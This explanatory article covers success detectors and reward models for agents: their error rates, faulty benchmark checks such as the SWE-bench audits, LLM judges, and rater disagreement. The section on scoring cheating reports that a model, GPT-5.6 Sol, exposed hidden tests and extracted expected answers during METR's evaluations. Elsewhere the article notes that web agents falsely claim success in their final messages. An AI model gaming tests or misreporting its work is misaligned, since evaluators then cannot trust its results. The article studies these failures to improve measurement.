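# Success detectors for training agents, and why reward models trained on preference data generalise poorly

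## What is a success detector, and what is it used for?

A success detector is a program or model that judges whether an agent has done its task. For example, it might judge whether a robot told to "put the cup on the shelf" has left the cup standing there by the end of its attempt. Developers use these judgments to train agents, sort training data, compare finished systems and decide whether an agent should try again. Few real tasks come with an automatic test of success, so developers often train a detector on human annotations. Reward models trained this way are often accurate only for the tasks and narrow conditions that people annotated, as Du, Konyushkova and colleagues argue in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023).

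When a robot tries to put a cup on a shelf, the cup may end up upright on the shelf, on its side, half over the edge, or still in the gripper just above it. A person can usually tell at a glance whether the attempt succeeded. But a single robot-learning experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of attempts. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a benchmark for such judgements, describes how developers increasingly use a model to decide whether each attempt succeeded, and then treat its output as ground truth.

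The agent is the system that acts, here the robot arm and its software. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, now usually a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs motor commands. A trajectory, or episode, is the record of one attempt. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The agent makes an attempt, a person or program assigns it a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. The reward is the algorithm's only information about what the person wanted, so if a cup held above the shelf earns full reward, the policy can learn to hold the cup there instead of putting it on the shelf.

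A success detector is a function d(g, τ) that takes a task description g and a trajectory τ and returns yes or no. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, it is also a binary reward function. In the system that Du and colleagues built, the task description becomes a question, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", and the trajectory becomes a series of eight-frame video clips. The rule for combining the answers for each clip into one verdict depends on the task. For a robot inserting a gear, they check only the first and last clips, and count the trajectory as a success if the first shows a failure state and the last shows a success state. For errands in a simulated house, a yes on any one clip is enough.

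### Success, progress, preference and value

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods by what their outputs measure. The distinction matters because quite different outputs are all commonly called "reward". Suppose a robot arm is putting a cup on a shelf and has lifted it halfway. A success detector returns "no". A progress score, which places the attempt on a scale from 0 to 1, might return 0.5. A preference score ranks the attempt above one in which the arm dropped the cup and below one in which the cup reached the shelf. A value estimate predicts the reward still to come, which depends on the policy that continues from here, so it is higher under a skilled policy than under a clumsy one.

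If the arm places the cup and then knocks it off, the correct success verdict changes from yes to no, and an accurate progress score falls. Liang and colleagues point out that a value estimate can stay high if the arm is likely to recover.

Preference scores only rank attempts, so a higher score doesn't show that an attempt succeeded. For example, two attempts can both fail by leaving the cup on the floor, and one can still score higher because it was better. Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn a preference or progress score into a yes or no, and checking that cut-off requires success labels, which are human judgements of whether an attempt succeeded.

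A good test result for a progress score may also be weak evidence that the score can detect success. One common test checks whether the score rises over time during successful attempts. Liang and colleagues ran this test on a control that ignored the video and returned only the elapsed time. The control reached a correlation of 1.000, higher than any real evaluator in their study.

### Hand-written checks, human judges and learned detectors

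The oldest way to detect success is to write the criterion as code. For the cup, the code might test whether the cup's base is within a centimetre of the shelf surface and whether the gripper is open. This is very easy in a simulator, because the physics engine provides every object's exact position. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, describes SimpleVLA-RL, a system whose only reward is one bit per episode from such a check. Starting from a single demonstration per task, it reaches near-perfect performance in simulation. On a real robot, the cup's position has to be estimated from camera images, so the same code no longer has reliable inputs. Hand-written checks can also define the task incorrectly.

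Human judges need no code and can judge any task, but they are slow and disagree with one another. When several people rated the same trajectory, Du and colleagues used the majority vote to decide whether it succeeded and the median of the raters' first success frames to decide when. As an example of the labour involved, Navasardyan and colleagues report that RoboArena, a shared evaluation of robot policies, used 600 episodes across seven institutions to compare seven policies. They note that researchers more commonly compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials, too few to separate them with statistical confidence.

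A learned detector is a neural network that reproduces such human judgements on new trajectories. Many recent ones start from a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture or video. Once trained, the detector takes few resources to run on each attempt and needs no access to a simulator's internal state, but its accuracy depends on how well it generalises beyond its training data. Wan and colleagues find a trade-off across the field: the fewer resources a verdict takes, and the earlier and more often it is given, the less a high score reveals about the task. Even when no person watches the robot, human judgement is still the source of the training labels and the standard against which developers measure the detector.

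### Counting the errors

A detector can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a failed attempt that it marks as a success, and a false negative is a successful attempt that it marks as a failure. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, a method for improving robot policies, compared a VLM's plain yes-or-no output with their own labels on 40 trajectories:

| | Detector output: success | Detector output: failure |
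|---|---|---|
| Human label: success | 15 | 7 |
| Human label: failure | 8 | 10 |

The detector passed 15 of 22 true successes (68%) and rejected 10 of 18 true failures (56%). Its balanced accuracy, the mean of these two rates, was about 62%. Guessing gives 50%, whatever the mix of successes and failures. Plain accuracy does depend on the mix, so if nine attempts in ten fail, a program that always outputs "failure" is right 90% of the time, even though it never detects a success. In tests by Navasardyan and colleagues, RoboFAC-7B, a model built to analyse robot failures, output "failure" for almost everything. It scored 100% on a source that contained only failures, but its balanced accuracy on the other sources was between 50% and 55%.

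Precision is the share of attempts marked successful that did succeed: 15 of 23, or 65%. Since 55% of the 40 trajectories were successes to begin with, selecting by this detector would raise the share of good trajectories by only ten points. (With so few trajectories all these figures are rough. The 56% could easily be off by twenty points either way.)

Unlike balanced accuracy, precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. If only 100 attempts in 1,000 succeed and the two error rates stay as in the table, the detector passes about 68 of the 100 successes and 400 of the 900 failures, so its precision drops to about 15%. A weak policy produces this mix of successes and failures early in training, so precision measured on a competent policy is a poor guide to the detector's precision at that stage.

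### The four uses, and the errors that hurt each

Navasardyan and colleagues name four jobs for a detector: evaluating policies, filtering data, supplying the reward and triggering a retry. They tolerate different mistakes.

In evaluation, the two kinds of error partly cancel. The detector in the table was wrong on 15 of 40 trajectories, yet it would have reported a success rate of 57.5% where the true rate was 55%. That near-agreement is an accident of the mix. If a detector passes a share *a* of true successes and a share *b* of true failures, a policy with true success rate *p* gets the reported rate

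*b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*,

and *a* − *b* equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. At 62% balanced accuracy that factor is about 0.24, so a policy that improves from 20% to 60% appears to improve from 49% to 59%. The order of two policies survives as long as both meet the same error rates. If one of them fails in ways that look like success, the order can reverse, and the cost, in the summary that Wan and colleagues give, is that the developer ships the wrong version. They add that robot benchmarks report policies' success rates far more often than the error rate of the check behind them.

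False positives do more harm when a detector is used to filter training data. Guo and colleagues used theirs to sort trajectories generated by a learned video simulator, 500 per task in each round, and trained the policy to imitate only the trajectories it marked successful. A false negative loses one usable example, which the simulator can replace, but a false positive trains the policy to imitate a failure. They therefore stopped accepting every "yes" from the detector and required it to assign "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives. Although some false positives remained, the policy's mean success rate over five real-robot tasks rose from 46% to 87% after two rounds, compared with 75% for a policy trained on successful real attempts without the simulated ones.

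When the detector's verdict is used as the reward, false positives again do more harm than false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) tested this by randomly flipping the outputs of a correct reward function. Learning deteriorated sharply as more failures earned a positive reward, but missed successes did much less damage. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found the same asymmetry in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent given false rewards for following instructions learned more slowly than it did with no instruction rewards. This is plausibly because the policy can still learn the right behaviour from other successes when one is missed, whereas a false reward reinforces something else. False negatives still do some harm. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) shows both errors in a Google DeepMind model for robotics, which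 gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel, and two out of five to one that had pulled a drawer open as asked. The first error can reinforce the wrong behaviour, and the second weakens the learning signal.

Random flips probably understate the danger of false positives in a reward, because a learned detector errs repeatedly on the same sort of case and reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well. Wan and colleagues distinguish training a policy against the score, where one rare region of wrongly high scores can be enough to make the score unusable, from filtering or ranking trajectories produced without access to the score, where occasional errors average out.

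The last use of a success detector is to decide whether a robot should stop or try again. If a robot arm is putting a cup down, a false positive ends the attempt with the cup still in the gripper, and a false negative sends the arm back to a cup that is already in place, which it may then knock over. Which error is worse depends on the task. Judging a finished attempt can trigger a second try, but it comes too late to prevent a collision. To prevent collisions, developers use monitors that predict failure while the robot is still moving. For these monitors, Wan and colleagues give damaged hardware as the consequence of an error.

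### Distribution shift

All these calculations assume that the detector's error rates have not changed since they were measured. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on, can change both rates without any visible sign. Even changes that a person would hardly notice can have this effect. Du and colleagues give the examples of a camera that moves, extra objects in the scene, and an instruction that reads "lift a toy duck object" where the training data had "lift a rubber duck". A standard reward model, trained for fixed tasks and conditions, typically needs a new annotated dataset and another round of training to handle such changes.

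Statistical calibration does not remove the problem. SAFE, a failure monitor that Wan and colleagues describe, has a bound on how often it will flag a successful attempt as failing, but the bound holds only if calibration attempts and later attempts follow the same distribution, so it can fail on new tasks. Training also shifts the distribution, since each policy update changes the trajectories that the detector has to classify.

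## Why do hand-written success checks go wrong?

A hand-written check gives the same verdict on the same result every time, so its errors come from the criterion. Whoever writes the check has to decide what counts as success before seeing any attempts, then reduce it to something a program can test, such as an exact string or a file name. This is hard even for tasks with a definite answer. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WebArena, a set of test tasks on copies of real websites. The task was to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The check accepted only the exact string "Acadia National Park", so it recorded a failure.

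A hand-written check that is too strict produces false negatives, because it rejects valid solutions its author did not foresee. Checks can also be too lenient and produce false positives. For example, a check that only tests whether a report file exists would pass an empty file.

Strict checks can reject successful attempts over small details. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a manual review of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Two annotators found 37 and 35 successful attempts that the scripts had rejected, 34 of them in common. In one, the agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only a few names, such as "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and "Mount Hua.jpg". In another, the agent added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the script checked only column C. The annotators also reviewed every attempt that the scripts had passed and found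 no false positives.

### AgentRewardBench

Lù and colleagues measured both errors for web agents, which are language models that operate a browser. They collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models. The 351 tasks came from five existing benchmarks and ranged from online shopping to IT administration. Six expert web-agent researchers reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning in these trajectories and recorded whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it caused unwanted side effects and whether it got stuck repeating itself. On the subset of trajectories with a second annotator, the two annotators agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

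The researchers then compared the benchmarks' own rule-based checks with these labels. The checks' precision was 83.8%, but their recall, the share of true successes that they passed, was only 55.9%. Low recall makes agents look less capable than they are, and it does not affect all agents equally. These are the success rates on WebArena, in percent:

| Agent's model | Experts | Rule-based checks | GPT-4o as judge |
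|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 30.8 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 27.6 |

The rule-based checks gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate 24 points lower than the experts did, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL's by only 4. They also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. With at most 100 tasks per agent, a four-point gap is only a few attempts. But the checks also reversed the order of these two agents on a second benchmark, and on a third they scored them equally where the experts had GPT-4o ahead by 14 points.

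The last column comes from a language-model judge, a success detector that needs no task-specific code. This judge overestimated all four agents, and it too ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o.

Lù and colleagues tested 12 such judges. The most precise, GPT-4o with a text description of the final page, reached 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. About three in ten of the attempts it passed were therefore failures, which the researchers consider too many for filtering training data or measuring agents.

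Many of these false positives occurred because the judge relied on the agent's own account. In one case, the user asked for the product page for the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the page for the second item in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge marked the task as successful. In another, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent stopped after putting the right cereal in the basket, but the judge's explanation described a completed purchase.

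### WebJudge and the judges of 2026

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebJudge, a judge designed to avoid some of these mistakes. A language model first lists the requirements in the instruction. It then describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps only the relevant ones, so that a long attempt doesn't overload the judge. Finally, it judges the attempt using the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions. WebJudge ignores the agent's closing message, which often contains false claims. On 300 tasks on live websites, a version using OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with human annotators 85.7% of the time.

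WebJudge exceeded 70% precision on AgentRewardBench, reaching 73.7% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini. The o4-mini version achieved this partly by rejecting more attempts, including many successful ones. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate of 33.3% on WebArena, while experts put it at 55.1%. Its estimates of agents' success rates were off by an average of 10.5 percentage points, slightly more than the rule-based checks' 9.8. The GPT-4o version was less precise, but its estimates were off by an average of only 5.9 points.

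Newer judges show the same trade-off. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges built on generative models on 292 AgentRewardBench trajectories and found 77–89% precision but only 35–65% recall. Judges can now exceed the 70% ceiling on precision, but those that do can miss more than half of the true successes.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stronger model solves the problem. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in the judge from WebVoyager, an older web benchmark, cut the share of failures that the judge passed from 45% to 10%, but raised the share of successes that it rejected from 24% to 44%. WebJudge changed in the same way, so much of the gain in precision came from stricter judging.

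The Universal Verifier writes a list of criteria from the instruction alone, before it receives any record of the attempt. It then searches the screenshots for evidence on each criterion and separately checks for side effects, such as an unrequested warranty in the basket. It wrongly passed 1% of failed attempts in one set of 140 trajectories and 8% in a second set of 106. The 8% is the better guide because its designer had used the first set to improve the system. The verifier still rejected about three in ten true successes in each set.

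The choice of judge can nearly halve an agent's reported success rate. Rosset and colleagues used the Universal Verifier to rescore existing attempts at WebVoyager's tasks by Fara-7B, a small web agent. The success rate was 74.6% under WebVoyager's own judge and 37.9% under the Universal Verifier. The true rate probably lies between the two, because WebVoyager's judge is lenient and the Universal Verifier is strict.

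*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to phones, with 931 human-labelled attempts. Judges were right on 76% to 91% of them, depending on the method and the model. Among the attempts that nearly every method misjudged, judges using GPT-5-mini mostly rejected successes, often because they relied on the last screenshot and missed earlier evidence. Judges using Qwen2.5-VL mostly accepted failures, for example by overlooking the word "nearest" in a request for the nearest car park.

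Wang and colleagues also found that, across 30 combinations of method and model, a judge's precision had no correlation with how well it ranked agents, while balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.87. The 70% result is therefore most relevant to filtering and training, where false positives do the most damage.

### When a hand-written check works well

In the same phone study, hand-written checks did better than language-model judges on AndroidWorld, one of its six source benchmarks. Each AndroidWorld task has a program that inspects the state of the phone, so it does not have to match the wording of an answer. Wang and colleagues found that these programs agreed with human labels on 94.6% of attempts, compared with 88.8% to 92.2% for three language-model judges. An agent trained with the programs as its reward also succeeded more often than agents trained with the judges.

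A hand-written check can be very accurate if it reads the relevant state directly and someone has built it carefully for that task. But this takes a lot of labour, because each new task or app needs its own program. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a system for desktop tasks in which a model writes the programs instead. In an audit of 160 attempts, its generated checks agreed with expert reviewers 82.5% of the time, so roughly one verdict in six was wrong. The tasks differ from AndroidWorld's, so the two agreement figures aren't directly comparable.

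### The SWE-bench audits

Software seems like the easiest case for a hand-written check because programmers already write tests for their code. SWE-bench takes problems from public software projects. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before the fix. It writes a change and succeeds if the change passes hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such problems that OpenAI selected in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates for unfair tests and vague descriptions.

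Even this review left many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, namely those that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of implementation that the description did not mention. For example, the tests for one problem in pylint, a tool for checking Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. A correct solution that gives this function another name fails.
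- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One problem in the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a fix for three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The audit found faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it covered, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the 362 unaudited problems, because unfair tests are more common among problems that a capable model fails. The sample would also have missed most problems with very lenient tests, because a test that passes wrong solutions makes a problem look easy.

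An overly strict test can also measure memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify. The model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's release notes. A model without that knowledge could write an equally good fix and fail.

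OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 as possibly faulty. Only these 286 received a full review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

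By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the public tasks. If at least 27.4% of tasks were broken, at most 72.6% were sound, so some of those passes must have come from broken tasks. Models can pass some broken tasks because the tests cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose insufficient coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share the agent review found.

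*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already reported lenient tests as a common fault the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark. The post describes using Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen problems. In one, people were supposed to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address, so neither tested the new feature. In another, the original developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The tests required this mistaken behaviour, so a correct solution would fail. A language model's audit can contain errors, but a random sample is more likely to include lenient tests than a sample of problems that models fail.

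### How to score an agent that cheats

In both SWE-bench audits the faults were already in the tests. An agent can also create a false positive by interfering with the check or finding the answer that the check uses. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the capabilities of AI models, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks to estimate their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. On one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, and it detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

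The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task, although it might have managed it honestly, while scoring it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, so the verdicts on a few attempts can change the estimate a lot.

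METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. It also notes that the wording of the task and the prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a count of cheating attempts depends partly on how the evaluators wrote their instructions.

### What a learned detector can and cannot repair

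Hand-written checks fail when file names or phrasing vary, because someone has to list every acceptable variant in advance. They also go out of date. When Xue and colleagues examined 650 randomly selected tasks from Mind2Web, an earlier dataset of tasks on real websites, 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. A learned detector needs no list of variants, so it can accept a full sentence that names the right park, and one detector can judge attempts at many different tasks. In AgentRewardBench, this flexibility gave the learned judges higher recall than hand-written checks.

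A learned detector cannot resolve ambiguity in what the user meant. Rosset and colleagues describe a user who asks for a restaurant table through one booking site and gets it through another. They count this as a success unless the user made clear that the site mattered, but other annotators could reasonably disagree, and a detector trained on their labels would learn a different rule. Tasks such as writing a good summary leave more room for disagreement. A yes-or-no verdict can also hide the reason for a failure. If an agent finds the right product but a login page blocks the purchase, the task has failed even though the agent did nothing wrong. The Universal Verifier therefore scores the agent's conduct and the outcome separately.

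A detector also cannot use facts missing from the record of the attempt. Wang and colleagues found that judges rejected some successful attempts because no screenshot showed the relevant change on the phone. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that can operate the environment to collect such evidence, for example by opening a settings page to check whether the agent changed it.

Human labels also contain errors. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 AgentRewardBench attempts that experts had labelled successful and, using their own guidelines, judged 8 of them to be failures. In their study, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcomes after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, but Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures that the annotators had missed. A detector trained on the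 original labels would learn to pass such attempts, and a test based on those labels would count a correct rejection as an error.

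## What counts as success when the task is a matter of judgement?

Annotators can resolve some disagreements about success by looking at the record again, but others persist even after everyone has seen all of it. Du and colleagues give the example of an agent told to "generate an entertaining story". People can read the whole story and still disagree about whether the agent succeeded.

A judge of a story can read the whole text, whereas a judge of a phone task sometimes lacks a screenshot of the relevant change.

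The instruction can still be vague. "Entertaining" could mean a bedtime story for a five-year-old or a thriller for an adult, and two raters who imagine different readers may give different verdicts on the same text. A developer can fix this by asking the user or writing a fuller instruction. But two adults who both judge the text as a thriller for adults can still disagree because their tastes differ, and no further information about the story or the instruction would settle that.

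Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the sources of disagreement between annotators in human preference data into ten categories. They found that most disagreements came from factors such as vague tasks and response style. Developers often treat these disagreements as random noise, and standard reward models and language-model judges failed to account for them.

### Is there a correct yes-or-no label?

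Suppose 60% of readers would call a story entertaining and 40% would not. If the story is for one user, her verdict can be the correct label, because the agent succeeded if it entertained her. But the next user may disagree with her, and collecting labels from every user would take a lot of work. If the developer instead asks one reader chosen at random, the label is "yes" 60% of the time, and labels from two readers chosen this way disagree 48% of the time.

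The usual alternative is to ask several people and take the majority verdict. With three randomly chosen raters, the majority says yes if all three do (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). The total probability is 0.648. Two independent panels disagree if one says yes and the other says no, which happens with probability 2 × 0.648 × 0.352, or about 46%. Tripling the number of raters has therefore made the label only slightly more repeatable. Much larger panels do better:

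| Raters per panel | Chance that the majority says yes | Chance that two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 3 | 65% | 46% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 4% |

This also limits how accurate a detector can appear. If every story in a test split readers 60 to 40 and the labels came from panels of three, the best possible detector would always output "yes" and would match about 65% of the labels. (Even for errands in a simulated house, human judges reach only about 88%.)

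A panel of 101 raters gives a repeatable label, but the label still depends on who the raters are. The table assumes that the developer draws them at random from one population. If the story is horror, large panels recruited from a forum for horror fans may say yes every time, while large panels of romance readers say no every time, and neither group is wrong about the story.

A third option is to keep the distribution of verdicts and label the story 0.6. A detector could then predict the share of readers who would say yes, and a developer could test it by checking whether stories with a prediction of 0.6 entertain about 60% of new readers. If the developer trains the detector on individual votes, using the standard loss function for yes-or-no predictions, the best output for this story is 0.6. With majority labels, the best output would overstate the share of readers who like the story,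 at 0.648 for panels of three and about 0.98 for panels of 101.

The developer still has to choose how to turn the predicted share into a measure of success. If the share is the reward, training favours a story that 60% of readers mildly enjoy over one that 30% love. If the developer sets a cut-off instead, they have to decide whether 60% is enough.

The last option is to judge the story against a stated standard, such as "has a twist that earlier events prepare for, and takes less than ten minutes to read". Raters can be right or wrong about whether a story meets this standard, and they can cite passages to support their verdicts, although a story that meets it could still bore every reader.

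When readers disagree about whether a story is entertaining, the instruction "generate an entertaining story" doesn't determine whether the story should be labelled a success. The story has a correct label only once someone has specified whose judgement counts or what standard applies.

### What a majority vote discards

Majority voting works well when raters make independent mistakes about a fact. If three raters are each right 90% of the time about whether a cup is on a shelf, their majority is right 97% of the time. Majority voting is therefore a sensible way to settle most disagreements about household errands, which is how Du and colleagues use it. But the 40% of readers who found the story boring haven't made a mistake, so outvoting them discards information about how readers responded.

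A majority-vote label omits the size of the majority. With large panels, a story that 60% of readers enjoy and one that 95% enjoy both get a "yes". If that label is the reward, the agent gains almost nothing by making the first story as popular as the second.

The vote also does not show who disagreed. If the same 40% of readers are in the minority on story after story, an agent trained on majority labels could earn nearly full reward without ever entertaining those readers, and a developer who looked only at the labels could not tell.

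The raters' reasons are lost too. One may have found the story too long and another the ending predictable, but both verdicts become a "no". Preference data also leaves out people's reasons. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that people weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity when they choose between two responses, but the reward model receives only the choice. It may then learn a superficial pattern, such as a preference for longer responses.

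### Reward models for creative writing

Researchers have tested how well reward models predict people's taste in stories. These tests mostly use comparisons, because readers can often say which of two stories they prefer without deciding whether either counts as a success.

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) took their comparisons from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. For each pair of stories with the same prompt, they treated the one with more upvotes as better. They removed stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with similar totals. They kept only pairs in which the winner was the newer story, so that extra time online could not explain its lead. Finally, they balanced the lengths, because 65% of the winners were longer than the losers.

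On 2,480 test pairs, the best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the higher-voted story 73% of the time. Reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. Some of these reward models had only about a billion parameters, so training on relevant comparisons mattered more than size.

Fein and colleagues then tested one of their trained reward models on new stories written by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The model ranked the stories for each of 40 prompts, and 10 to 13 people compared the highest-ranked story with the lowest-ranked. They chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41% of the time, which is a small margin for stories at opposite ends of a ranking.

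Some of the drop from 78% to 57% may come from disagreement between readers, rather than from the model being worse at judging AI-written stories. An upvote total combines the verdicts of many readers, while the second test counted individual choices. If 60% of readers prefer one story, even a perfect predictor of the majority matches only 60% of individual choices. The 57% figure doesn't show how many of the mismatches were due to disagreement and how many to the model's errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same stories, which suggests that the trained model had learned something about readers' taste that Claude had not.

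The 78% also measures agreement with one group, Reddit users. Fein and colleagues note that these users skew male, educated and middle-aged, and that they upvote partly for social reasons. When the researchers read 50 of the pairs, they found that winning stories often had a twist or surprising humour. A different group of readers might reward other qualities.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) used trained annotators instead of upvotes. They collected 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese, from poems to advertisements, and removed texts with factual errors, serious grammatical faults or clear departures from the prompt. Annotators scored each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality. They included a pair in the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

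Four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7%, and 14 general-purpose language models averaged 53.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better. The abstract credits this group with 81.8%, but that is the English score of its best member, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The average for the three models over both languages is about 65%. (The individual scores need some caution, because two different models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres.)

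If the 81.8% figure is right, disagreement between annotators can't fully explain the near-chance scores, since one model could predict most of the labels. Even so, both benchmarks are probably easier than the task in practice, where a detector also has to judge stories that divide readers. Fein and colleagues removed pairs with similar votes, and Ying and colleagues removed pairs without a majority.

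The two benchmarks also conflict on whether written reasoning helps. In LitBench, it lowered a trained model's accuracy from 78% to 72%. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges that reason with judges that answer directly, then used both kinds to train models to write stories. At each training step, the model wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and the algorithm made stories like it more likely. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the model trained with the direct judge was the better writer.

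For example, Raychev and colleagues trained a writing model with a direct judge of 4 billion parameters, and its stories reached a peak rating of 961, based on wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. A reasoning judge of the same size was more accurate but was a worse source of reward. The model trained with it peaked at 803 and then fell to 501.

These ratings came from another learned model, which agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of human-written pairs. It could systematically misjudge some AI-written stories, and a follow-up with a different learned evaluator was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two types of judge differently, so reasoning may not have caused the difference in results.

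### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge scores separately. It turns a vague goal into a stated standard, and it preserves some of the reasons that a single label discards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes how they extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no checkable answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this on medical and scientific questions. Their method has four steps:

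1. A language model reads a question and a reference answer and writes a rubric for that question, with an average of 7.5 criteria.
2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The labels correspond to weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
3. The agent, here a language model, writes 16 answers to the question. A judge model decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
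4. The reward for an answer is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

In symbols, if criterion *j* has weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, the reward is

*r* = Σ *w<sub>j</sub>c<sub>j</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>j</sub>*.

With a single criterion this is an ordinary success detector.

One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, which are using the formula and recommending the lower dose. It has three important ones, which are explaining why the first dose is partial, showing the calculation through to the adjusted dose, and using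 the patient's data. It also has one optional criterion (interpreting a blood test) and one pitfall (ignoring the risk of overcorrection). The weights add up to 5.3.

Suppose an answer applies the formula, uses the patient's data and interprets the blood test, but recommends all 780 units. It meets criteria worth 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, so its reward is 2.0 / 5.3, or 0.38. Another answer recommends 150 units and explains the risk, but leaves out the calculation, the patient's data and the blood test. Its reward is 2.6 / 5.3, or 0.49. Training would favour the safer answer, but only slightly.

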